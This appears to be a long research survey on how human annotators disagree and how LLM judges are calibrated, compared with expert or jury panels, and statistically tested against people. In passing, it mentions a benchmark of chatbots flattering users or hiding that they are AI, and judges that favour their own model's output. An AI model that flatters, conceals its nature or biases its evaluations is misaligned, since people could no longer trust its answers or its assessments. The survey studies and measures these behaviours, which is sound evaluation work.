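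Lyu and colleagues first checked how much they could achieve by changing one layer, using the test item's own human ratings to choose the change. This reduced the average distance to 0.179. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the judge chooses among only three to six ratings, and there are many ways to adjust so few probabilities by changing thousands of internal values. It is harder to predict the right change for an item that nobody has labelled.

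The add-on mainly reduces the number of trained values. On a dataset of chatbot replies rated for helpfulness, it trains about 115,000 values, while fine-tuning trains 10.1 million. It doesn't reduce training time as reliably. On ChaosNLI, the add-on took 238 minutes to train and fine-tuning took 111.

Each add-on also needs labels for its own task. An add-on trained on a different benchmark had an average ranked probability score of 0.850, compared with 0.473 for one trained on the benchmark it was tested on (lower is better). Dirichlet calibration transferred better, with a score of 0.732.

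All four judges are small open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models might be less overconfident to begin with, or might represent disagreement differently. The method requires access to a model's internal state, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use it.

### Predicting disagreement without training

Language models that could predict disagreement unaided would save the expense of collecting several labels per item. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared 60 combinations of model size, prompt and reasoning method.

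Asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On a random sample of items, the stated share was closer to the human share in 92.5% of comparisons. Repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label, so a developer who tests only for majority accuracy could choose the method that is worse at predicting disagreement.

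The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built from the same base and trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The reasoning models came closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on items that had divided annotators. Longer reasoning rarely helped.

But when an ordinary chat model reasoned step by step before answering, it improved in 70% of comparisons on the divided items. Ni and colleagues suggest that the problem is the reasoning models' training, which rewards finding one correct answer. They read 40 cases where a reasoning model and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account.

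The researchers chose divided items, on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a judge that always answered 50% would never be more than 17 points from the true share. The best language-model setting on each dataset had an average error of between 16 and 18 points. The models were therefore probably no better than always answering 50%, and the reasoning models may have done worse mainly because they gave more extreme shares.

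A better test is whether a model predicts more disagreement for items on which people disagree more. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46 for hate speech but only 0.23 for chatbot preferences. A much smaller model fine-tuned on thousands of human-labelled items reached 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for chatbot preferences, so training on human labels doesn't guarantee good predictions either.

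In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label 2,000 online comments with one of 28 emotions. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness. The correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of people's ranged from 0.20 to 0.24. For RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on labels from the same collection, it was 0.47. The comparison gives RoBERTa an unfair advantage if its training data included any of the 2,000 comments.

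Even when all annotators chose the same emotion, the four larger models often gave other answers, so not all of their error comes from failing to predict disagreement. They did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as approval. Adjusting the models' output reduced its divergence from the human shares by at most 14%.

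Inoshita and colleagues point out that randomness in a model's answers differs from disagreement between people. Increasing the randomness spreads out the answers but adds no information about who would object to a comment or why. The study also relied on repeated sampling, which did worse than stated shares in the experiments by Ni and colleagues, so its results may understate what the models can do.

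One possible remedy is to reward a reasoning model for matching its confidence to the share of annotators who chose the same label. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. The model gives a label, an explanation and a confidence score, and part of its reward is 1 minus the difference between the confidence and the share. If the model and 60% of annotators call a comment offensive, this part of the reward is 1 for a confidence of 0.60 and 0.61 for a confidence of 0.99. Lu and colleagues report that this brought the models' confidence closer to human disagreement while preserving their accuracy on majority labels. The result fits the suspicion that rewarding a single right answer does more harm than reasoning itself.

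In most other work, a judge's confidence is its estimated probability that its label matches the majority's. If 60% of people label an item "harmful" and 40% do not, a judge can be rightly certain that "harmful" is the majority label. Its 100% confidence is then perfectly calibrated, but anyone who read it as the share of people who agree would overlook the 40% who disagree.

### Predicting each annotator

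Another way to estimate the shares is to predict how each person would label an item and then count the predicted labels. This approach performed best in the third Learning With Disagreements competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the label distribution for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label.

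The three best teams on the first task all predicted individual annotators' labels and computed the distribution from those predictions. The winning system, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of a person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, then asked how that person would label a new item. These examples helped greatly, but adding the person's demographic details made almost no difference. Another team used a smaller fine-tuned model, which did perform better when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

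Individual labels were still hard to predict. On irony, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show that a system could predict the views of new people, as a developer would usually need it to.

The organizers replaced cross-entropy, which they had used in earlier editions, because previous work had found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. One drawback is that even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits on a 60/40 item, compared with zero on a unanimous one. For unordered labels, they added up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares of each label. For ordered labels, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to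 turn one distribution into the other. Both are easier to interpret than cross-entropy, but they can favour a judge that exaggerates agreement when items have few labels.

### Slips, sampling and decisions

A judge that predicts the share of annotators who choose each label will also predict their mistakes. If all annotators agree about an item but 10% mislabel it by accident, a judge that correctly predicts the 90/10 split will indicate a minority view that none of them holds.

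Asking annotators to review their labels can help separate mistakes from real disagreement. In VariErr, one of the datasets in the competition, four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices. They then judged whether each explanation, their own included, was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and more likely a real difference of opinion if that annotator defends it when others reject it. The competition used only the first-round labels, so systems also earned credit for predicting mistakes.

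The shares also depend on who the annotators are. Lyu and colleagues found that in SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, crowdworkers' average ratings had almost no correlation with those of experts (0.01 to 0.07). For about half of the summaries, all five crowd ratings were identical. The researchers used only the three experts' ratings. A judge trained on the crowdworkers' ratings would have learned a very different distribution.

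Bazaid and Zubiaga had to decide whose views to include before they could measure disagreement about sexism. In an early pilot, they accepted anyone living in the relevant country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to be nationals who were born in the country and still lived there. Each of the three dialects had two men and one woman as its final annotators, all aged between 20 and 31. Their labels can't be used to predict how a country's population would divide, or how its older women would.

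This is a good reason to state the population, but not to prefer majority labels, which depend just as much on the choice of annotators. Shares at least show how close the vote was. If a developer later learns that the annotators included too few older people, the developer can reweight separate shares for each age group, but not a single majority label.

A platform must either show a reply or block it, so even with predicted shares, someone has to choose the share of objections at which it will be blocked. Predicting shares makes that threshold easier to change. A judge trained on majority labels underestimates the share of people who object when they are in the minority. One trained on shares should estimate it accurately, so the developer can move the threshold without collecting new labels.

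A threshold gives every objection equal weight. If 40% of panelists call a reply about medication harmful, the result is the same whether they are unusually cautious or include every pharmacist on the panel.

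## Judges that follow experts or a chosen panel

A developer who wants the pharmacists' objections to count for more has to choose whose labels the judge should follow. Most datasets contain labels from whichever annotators took the job. The developer can instead collect labels from a chosen population, such as doctors or a platform's users, or from a panel with a fixed number of seats for each group.

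Developers usually justify their choice of annotators by competence or by representation. Pharmacists may know something about a reply that other people don't, and a panel may need members whose views would be lost in a general vote. Either way, the developer is replacing one population of annotators with another.

### How adjudication settles a label

Competence matters most when the right label depends on details that people easily miss. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for damage caused by diabetes. They grade the damage on a five-step scale from "none" to "proliferative", and the early signs can be only a few pixels wide. The researchers settled the gold labels by adjudication:

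1. Three retina specialists graded every photograph independently.
2. They went back over every photograph on which their grades differed, partly in live sessions.
3. They discussed each one until all three accepted the same grade, which became the gold label.

The test set had 1,813 usable photographs. The table shows how many of the moderate or worse cases doctors had found before any discussion, measured against the adjudicated grades.

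| Who graded | Moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of three specialists | 88.1% |
| One ophthalmologist (general eye doctor) | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

False alarms were rare in every row. The specialists' vote missed 25 of the 210 cases, which only the discussion brought to light.

The grades suggest that a dissenter had often noticed something and convinced the others, and that agreement did not come mainly from discussion wearing people down. Pressure to conform would mostly pull a lone dissenter towards the other two, but the final grade differed from the majority's on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. On 80 photographs, most of the specialists first saw no disease, but all three ended up agreeing that there was some.

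A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 20%, the disagreement was about whether a mark was real or an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and in 16% it was about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. One doctor can point out most of these things to another.

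The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so if all three missed the same sign, their error became the gold label. They were also scored against a consensus that they had helped to form, with no other kind of scan to check it.

Better gold labels can change how much a judge seems to have improved. The AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.952 for an older model to 0.986 for the new one when measured against the specialists' majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the adjudicated grades. Krause and colleagues credit much of the improvement to choosing the model's settings with a small set of adjudicated photographs, about 0.22% the size of the training set. They also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and changed the model, so the contribution of adjudication alone is unclear.

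### When a settled label is really a ruling

Some of the specialists' disputes arose because the official definitions were unclear, not because anyone had overlooked a sign. For example, the definitions did not settle whether numerous haemorrhages in a certain kind of photograph meant moderate or severe disease. Many of the disputes disappeared after the specialists agreed on more precise definitions.

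The clearest case is macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Doctors can infer it from fatty deposits nearby, but the specialists disagreed about how near the deposits had to be. Some counted those within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). The agreed protocol also used two disc diameters for the photographs used to choose the model's settings, but only one for the test set. Three experts could therefore all label a photograph positive in one set and negative in the other without misreading it. They were applying an adopted rule, as annotators do in prescriptive labelling.

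An adjudicated label can thus mean that someone found an error, that the annotators chose a definition, or that one of them gave in, and the label looks the same in each case. In SalamahBench, a third expert settled 204 disputes about safety, but readers cannot tell from the final labels which disputes involved a mistake.

A developer can tell these cases apart only by keeping each person's first label and the reason for any change, along with the final label. Other people can check a reason such as "there is a microaneurysm at the upper left". If the reason is a definition, it belongs in the written instructions, where the judge can learn it too. If someone changed a label only because the other two disagreed, the final label shows which view prevailed.

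*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one of the views can be right. She also lists how to separate errors from genuine variation as an open problem. A second panel would help, because two panels should agree that a microaneurysm was missed but might well draw the line between "moderate" and "severe" in different places.

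### Experts who disagree with each other

Experts can disagree widely at first when judging fuzzier requirements. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) asked three people who had written about automatic summarization to rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.413, lower than the 0.492 for crowdworkers who rated the same summaries.

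The crowdworkers were probably still the worse annotators. One summary was factually correct but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Crowdworkers' scores tended to be similar on all four qualities, as if they were rating a general impression four times, and people can agree with each other more because they make fewer distinctions.

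The experts' alpha rose to 0.713 after a second round, in which they re-examined scores that were more than two points apart. If two experts were within a point of each other, only the third had to look again, and could see their scores while doing so. Otherwise, all three looked again. Fabbri and colleagues admit that this could pull scores towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

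We can't tell from the rise in alpha whether the experts corrected mistakes or conformed. This version of alpha squares the gap between two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The second round sent only the largest gaps back for review and showed the experts the answer that would close them, so alpha would have risen sharply even if every change had been a concession. Relevance and coherence were still the most disputed qualities afterwards.

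Other projects have tried to prevent this. *OpinSummEval* (2023), a study of opinion summaries, let annotators discuss and refine the guidelines between rounds but forbade them to discuss particular scores. That removes the pressure to match a colleague's score, but annotators still repeated any batch with a kappa below 0.61, which also favours agreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between rounds. Part of the gain came from making a rule, as with the retina specialists' definitions. More comprehensive guidelines standardized how annotators assessed importance, which improved agreement on relevance.

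*TofuEval* (2024), which tests summaries of dialogues, shows that review can settle some disputes more easily than others. Annotators had marked some sentences as factually inconsistent when the fault was something else, such as an incomplete summary. The researchers read the annotators' written explanations and removed these false alarms. Agreement on relevance stayed hard to achieve even after several rounds of targeted feedback. A reviewer can usually demonstrate whether a source supports a sentence, while judgments about what is important depend more on the reader.

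### A judge scored against professionals

Professionals also disagree about work in their own field. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of language models on tasks from 44 occupations, had professionals from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. Because this is expensive, OpenAI also built a judge, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons:

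| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge and professional | 65.7% |
| Two professionals | 70.8% |

These agreement rates give partial credit for ties. The score is 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work wins, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two scores. A tie therefore counts as half agreement with a win for either side, and a judge that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The professionals are 20.8 points above that baseline and the judge is 15.7 points above it, which is a more substantial gap than the paper's "only 5%" suggests.

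The range derived earlier for two labels also holds for this score, so the most a judge could achieve is between 70.8% and 82.2%. The judge could be anywhere from 5 to more than 16 points below that limit.

The average also hides the judge's weakest area, the work of capable OpenAI models, where it agreed less with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own output. The judge's agreement with professionals and the professionals' agreement with each other were both highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a human's. As models improve, the comparisons become closer and professionals will probably disagree more often. OpenAI still recommends human comparison and does not consider the judge a full substitute.

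Members of a profession can have different tastes despite similar training and experience. The professionals in GDPval often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Two accountants may find the same error in a spreadsheet and still prefer different layouts.

### When to defer to experts

Deferring to experts is justified when they know a relevant fact that other annotators don't. A pharmacist may know that two drugs in a reply are dangerous together, while other annotators notice only that the reply is clear and friendly. If those annotators label the reply "not harmful", they are mistaken by their own standards, since most of them would change the label if they knew about the danger.

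Following experts is not warranted when the dispute is about values. A doctor knows better than most people how often a day's fast does harm, but has no special authority on whether an adult should be free to take the risk.

A developer could test whether a dispute comes from a difference in knowledge or in values by showing other annotators the expert's reasons and asking them to label the item again. If they change their labels, knowledge probably explained the difference. If they understand the reasons and keep their labels, they more likely weigh the considerations differently or hold different values. The test should present the facts without the expert's label, because people readily accept a label they are shown, as they did in the DyMT-ESB study.

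Many fuzzy requirements combine a question of fact with a question of values, so it may help to ask the two separately. Doctors could estimate how likely a reply is to cause an injury, and a broader panel could decide how much risk is acceptable. A single label from the doctors would mix their medical knowledge with their personal caution.

Experts can disagree even on factual questions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they checked.

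It can also be unclear who the experts are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study by Patton and colleagues in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled tweets about gangs differently from graduate students. Knowing what a local phrase means is a form of competence, just as recognizing a microaneurysm is. The paper also cites Waseem's finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowdworkers about hate speech. The activists may recognize allusions that crowdworkers miss, or they may hold a stricter view of what people should tolerate. If they disagree because their view is stricter, the case for following them has to rest on representation.

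### Predicting each annotator separately

A judge can represent particular people only if it keeps their labels apart. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three ways to do this with BERT, a small language model:

- a separate model for each annotator
- one model with an output for each annotator
- one model that processes the text in the same way for everyone, followed by a small layer trained separately for each annotator

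The last of these, the multi-task approach, learns about the text from everyone's labels and about each person from that person's labels. It can handle items that some people didn't label, because training on an item uses only the labels it received.

The researchers used 27,665 social media posts labelled for hate speech by a pool of 18 people, with about three labels per post, and comments from GoEmotions labelled for six emotions. On all seven yes-or-no tasks, the multi-task model did at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. The spread of its predicted labels also tracked disagreement among the labellers better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

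Keeping each person's labels separate can help even when the goal is to predict the majority label. Suppose two posts contain the same insult. Most of the three people who label the first post find the insult hateful, and most of a different three who label the second do not. A model trained on the majority labels then gets contradictory evidence, even though each of the six people may have been consistent.

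The greater attraction for developers is being able to decide after training whose labels should count. But the annotators of the hate speech posts labelled about 4,800 each, and few crowdsourced datasets have nearly as many labels per person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the need for so many labels from each person by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group instead. It reports that this gives better results than majority labels or individual models, and takes less computation to train than individual models. But the groups are based on how people label, so they may not match any population a developer wants to represent.

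### Jury learning

Jury learning lets a developer specify a panel by its composition. Gordon and colleagues demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each comment had five ratings, and most people had rated only about 20 comments. The method works as follows:

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in each. A seat might go to any woman, or to a Black conservative.
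2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment. It combines the text with each annotator's demographic details and what it has learned about that person, much as a film service predicts a customer's ratings.
3. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

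Drawing the jury repeatedly keeps one unusual juror, or one bad prediction, from deciding the outcome. It also shows how much the verdict depends on which jurors were drawn, since the system can report, for example, that 85% of the juries found the comment toxic.

The jury's composition decides the verdict on close items. Suppose members of group A would rate a comment 0.6 on average and members of group B would rate it 1.5. A jury with seven seats for A and five for B averages 0.975, which is below the threshold for toxicity. Moving one seat from A to B raises the average to 1.05, which is above it. The system can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, so the developer can see when a small change in the jury would change the decision.

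To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analysed the juries of 16. The share of non-White jurors on these juries was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the dataset. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts. Pairs of annotators had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4%) than about the rest (37.2%).

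The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different people, because the juries also used a better model. When the researchers used both models to predict the average rating of the ten people who had rated a comment, jury learning was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. Some verdicts would therefore have changed even if the jury had had the same makeup as the dataset's annotators. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury of that makeup, under the same model, would have isolated the effect of who was on the jury.

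Unlike the retina specialists, the simulated jurors also never talk to each other. On the 80 photographs where most specialists at first saw no disease, a jury simulated from their predicted grades would have voted for "none". Jury learning suits disputes in which jurors have all seen what matters and still differ, but adjudication is better when one person may have noticed something the others missed.

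### What group membership can and cannot predict

Reserving seats for groups makes sense only if membership is related to how people label. The relationship is often weak. Gordon and colleagues measured how far different models' predictions were from individual ratings on the five-point toxicity scale:

| What the model knows about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Demographic groups | 0.81 |
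| Demographic groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

Using group membership alone gave less than a third of the improvement. A single juror therefore represents a whole group poorly, and a model that assigned every Black woman the same opinion would often be wrong.

A panel's composition can change its verdict even when group membership only weakly predicts each member's label, because majority voting magnifies small average differences. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a reply harmful. Knowing someone's group raises the chance of guessing their label from 50% to only 55%. But a panel of 101 people from the first group would call the reply harmful 84% of the time, compared with 16% for a panel from the second.

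Ignoring annotators' groups also makes a classifier less accurate for some groups than for others. The ordinary toxicity classifier's average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. With jury learning, the errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

Measuring group differences reliably takes an unusual dataset, in which many people rate the same items. If each comment has only five annotators, two groups' ratings may differ because the groups rated different comments. The *DICES Dataset* (2023), the chatbot conversations introduced at the start, was built to avoid this, with over 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 conversations. *GRASP* (2023), a method for testing whether disagreement follows group lines, uses the part of the dataset in which the same 104 Americans labelled all 350 conversations on 16 aspects of safety, so any gap between groups must come from the people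 rather than from which conversations they rated.

Even so, dividing the 104 annotators by gender, race and age together leaves few people in each group. If a group has 25 members and half of them call a reply unsafe, the margin of error on that share is about 20 percentage points. Adding conversations would not make those 25 people more typical of their group, so an apparent gap between groups needs a statistical test that allows for differences between individuals. The DICES paper leaves open how many annotators each conversation needs and how group differences should affect decisions about safety.

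Small groups are a problem for jury learning too. Its test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. The model fills gaps with data from similar annotators, whose views can replace a small group's distinctive ones. Gordon and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for each group and collecting more labels where a group is too small. The system does not fill jury seats from a group with too few annotators, but it cannot detect whether the annotators it has are typical of their group.

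### Choosing the seats

Of the 16 moderators who designed juries, 13 mentioned diversity or equal representation, and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. These aims can conflict, because equal representation suggests using the same jury for every comment, whereas giving priority to targeted groups suggests putting more women on the jury for a comment about women. Jury learning allows either approach, and a developer can vary the jury's composition by topic.

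Choosing a panel therefore shifts the disagreement from how to label each item to who should sit on the panel. This is still some progress, because a developer can openly debate the makeup of one panel but not thousands of individual labels. Declining to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever labels the data becomes an implicit jury. In the toxicity dataset, that jury was 74% White, a makeup nobody had selected on principle.

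A developer who chooses a jury explicitly can still choose badly. They could leave out the people most likely to object, or use the jury's verdict to escape blame for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries on the same comments. Outsiders could then see which verdicts depend on who is on the jury, though someone must still have the authority to choose its members.

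## Testing a judge against a panel of people

Whichever people a developer decides to follow, someone has to check that the judge follows them. Researchers usually do this informally, by comparing how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If the two rates are close, they use the judge.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge with human labellers on a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or hiding that the chatbot is an AI system. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks a given requirement. Six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, with two people assigned to each. The judge matched a person's label 86.7% of the time, and the two people matched each other 88.9% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as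 people are with each other.

### What the informal comparison leaves open

The 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 90 replies, the margin of error on the human figure alone is about 6.5 percentage points, so the judge could be better than a typical annotator or clearly worse.

Similar percentages can also reflect different kinds of disagreement. The two annotators disagreed on 10 of the 90 replies, and because there were only two possible labels, the judge had to agree with one of them each time. The published figures imply that it contradicted both annotators on 7 of the 80 replies where they agreed. Those seven are worth a developer reading first, since a split between the annotators can't explain them.

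A single figure for the whole benchmark also averages very different requirements together. In a second study, Huang and colleagues collected labels for 180 more replies, 20 for each of nine requirements. Overall, people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time and with the judge 82.2%. On flattery, they agreed with each other 90% of the time and with the judge 70%. On whether a chatbot was imitating human speech, the judge agreed with people more often (82.5%) than they agreed with each other (75%). Twenty replies per requirement give only a rough estimate, but a developer who mainly cares about flattery shouldn't rely on the overall figure.

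The comparison also has no rule for how close is close enough. As shown earlier, a judge can agree with a person more often than people agree with each other. If people agree 88.9% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the best possible judge would match one person between 88.9% and 94.1% of the time. A judge that equals the human figure is therefore as good as a typical annotator, but it may still have room to improve. The typical annotator here was a member of the lab that built the benchmark, so the results may not hold for people who know less about the requirements.

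### Giving the judge and the person the same target

Huang and colleagues compared both the judge and the people with individual annotators. This avoided the mismatch in the image-rating study by Xu and colleagues, which compared the judge with a group's verdict but each person with another individual's rating.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, show how much such a mismatch can matter. They used 1,182 chatbot answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people, and had five language models score the same answers. One criterion, task quality, covered whether an answer met conditions that an annotator could verify. These are the average correlations for that criterion:

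| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A judge and one person | 0.418 |
| Two people | 0.474 |
| A judge and the average of three people | 0.519 |

The judges' scores are the same in the first and last rows, and only the target differs. Given how well the three people's scores correlate with each other, averaging them would be enough to raise 0.418 to 0.519. A researcher who compared only the last two rows would mistake this effect of averaging for evidence that the judges had outperformed people.

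The remedy is to set one person aside and score both that person and the judge against the average of the other two. The person's correlation with that average is about 0.55 and the judge's is about 0.49, so on this criterion the judges come close to people but don't beat them. (Mukherjee and colleagues report the angles whose cosines are these correlations.)

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea of setting one person aside into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

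1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out. Whoever has the higher share is closer to the group on that item.
3. Test whether the judge is closer at least as often as the person, after allowing the judge a margin for being cheaper. If so, the judge wins against that person.
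4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the annotator left out is called Anna, there are 100 items, and the margin is 10 percentage points. Here are two imaginary judges:

| | Judge closer | Equally close | Anna closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 12 items | 80 items | 8 items |
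| Second judge | 8 items | 80 items | 12 items |

The first judge wins easily (p is about 0.001). The second doesn't win. It is four points behind Anna, which is within the ten-point margin, but with 100 items the true gap could plausibly be larger than the margin (p is about 0.09). It would win with a margin of 20 points.

The margin therefore matters a great deal. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because expert labels cost more. These margins make sense financially, but they give a judge the most room to fall short on tasks where a developer hired experts because other people would miss the errors.

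The researchers tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Results often varied within a dataset. For example, in describing photographs of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when labels are categories, no judge can do better on this test than one that always gives the majority label. Such a judge is as close to the remaining annotators as the person left out if that person also gave the majority label, and matches more of them if the person gave another label. A judge that perfectly predicted a minority's labels would lose to most annotators, so the test suits a developer who has already chosen the majority view as the target.

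When annotators disagree a lot, it is hard to tell whether the judge or an individual annotator is closer to the rest, so the judge is less likely to pass. Calderon and colleagues see some value in this, since a failure may reveal unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators.

The main practical obstacle is that the same people must label many of the same items. Crowdworkers often label only a few items, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label.

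### Swapping one label in three

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test that doesn't need to know who the annotators were. It measures what happens to alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, when the judge takes one person's place:

1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels.
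3. Make a copy of the three labels and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the judge's label.
4. Calculate alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones.
5. Repeat several hundred times. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The default margin is a tenth of the disagreement between people, measured as 1 minus alpha. If the alpha between people is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may fall as low as 0.56.

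This margin is easier to interpret as a limit on how often the judge disagrees with people. Among three annotators there are three pairs, and replacing one annotator changes two of them. If the judge disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other, total disagreement therefore rises by two thirds of that, or 10%. So the judge may disagree with people at most 15% more often than they disagree with each other, assuming that it uses each label about as often as they do. In the first *EUDAIMONIA* study, people disagreed with each other on 11.1% of labels and with the judge on 13.3%, which is 20% more. By this standard the judge would narrowly miss, even before allowing for sampling error. (The test itself would need a third label for each reply.)

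Omar and colleagues first tried the new test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers and controlled how often the judge and the annotators made mistakes. With 200 items, judges more accurate than the annotators passed 98% of the time, while less accurate ones passed under 5% of the time. Where the Alternative Annotator Test could also be used, the new test accepted more of the better judges while wrongly accepting worse ones at the same rate.

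They then tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every medium, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 pairs (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when the researchers counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods. The second figure is probably too high, because each model had several attempts at the same test and some may have passed by luck.

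Whether a model passed depended mostly on the dataset. All the language models passed when the task was to infer a star rating from a restaurant review, but none passed when it was to judge how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was, or how lonely a writer seemed. People agreed very well about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of their labels with the best model's reduced alpha to 0.61.

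In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the judge replaced a person. One would expect this result from a judge that reliably gives the most common label.

One dataset, the CIFAR-10H set of tiny photographs described earlier, also has gold labels that don't come from the annotators in the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but most people agree about whether a photograph shows a cat, and fuzzy requirements rarely have gold labels to check against.

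### How many items, and how much agreement

About 100 items are often enough for Omar and colleagues' test. In the simulations, judges that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 items needed only about 115 on average. That average excludes models that failed with 300, some of which might have passed with more. A developer whose judge fails on 100 items may therefore want to collect more before rejecting it. Tasks with yes-or-no labels also require more items than tasks with several labels.

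Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, so a useless judge can pass when they barely agree. A judge that labels at random disagrees with people as often as chance predicts. When people's alpha is below about 0.13, that rate is no more than 15% above the rate at which people disagree with each other, which is within the margin. In the simulations, random judges began to pass when alpha dropped below 0.1.

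Five of the 20 datasets had an alpha below 0.2. One of these, in which people compared computer-generated voices, had an alpha of 0.01. Passing the test on such a dataset shows that replacing a person with the judge would change little, but the people's labels may not have contained much information.

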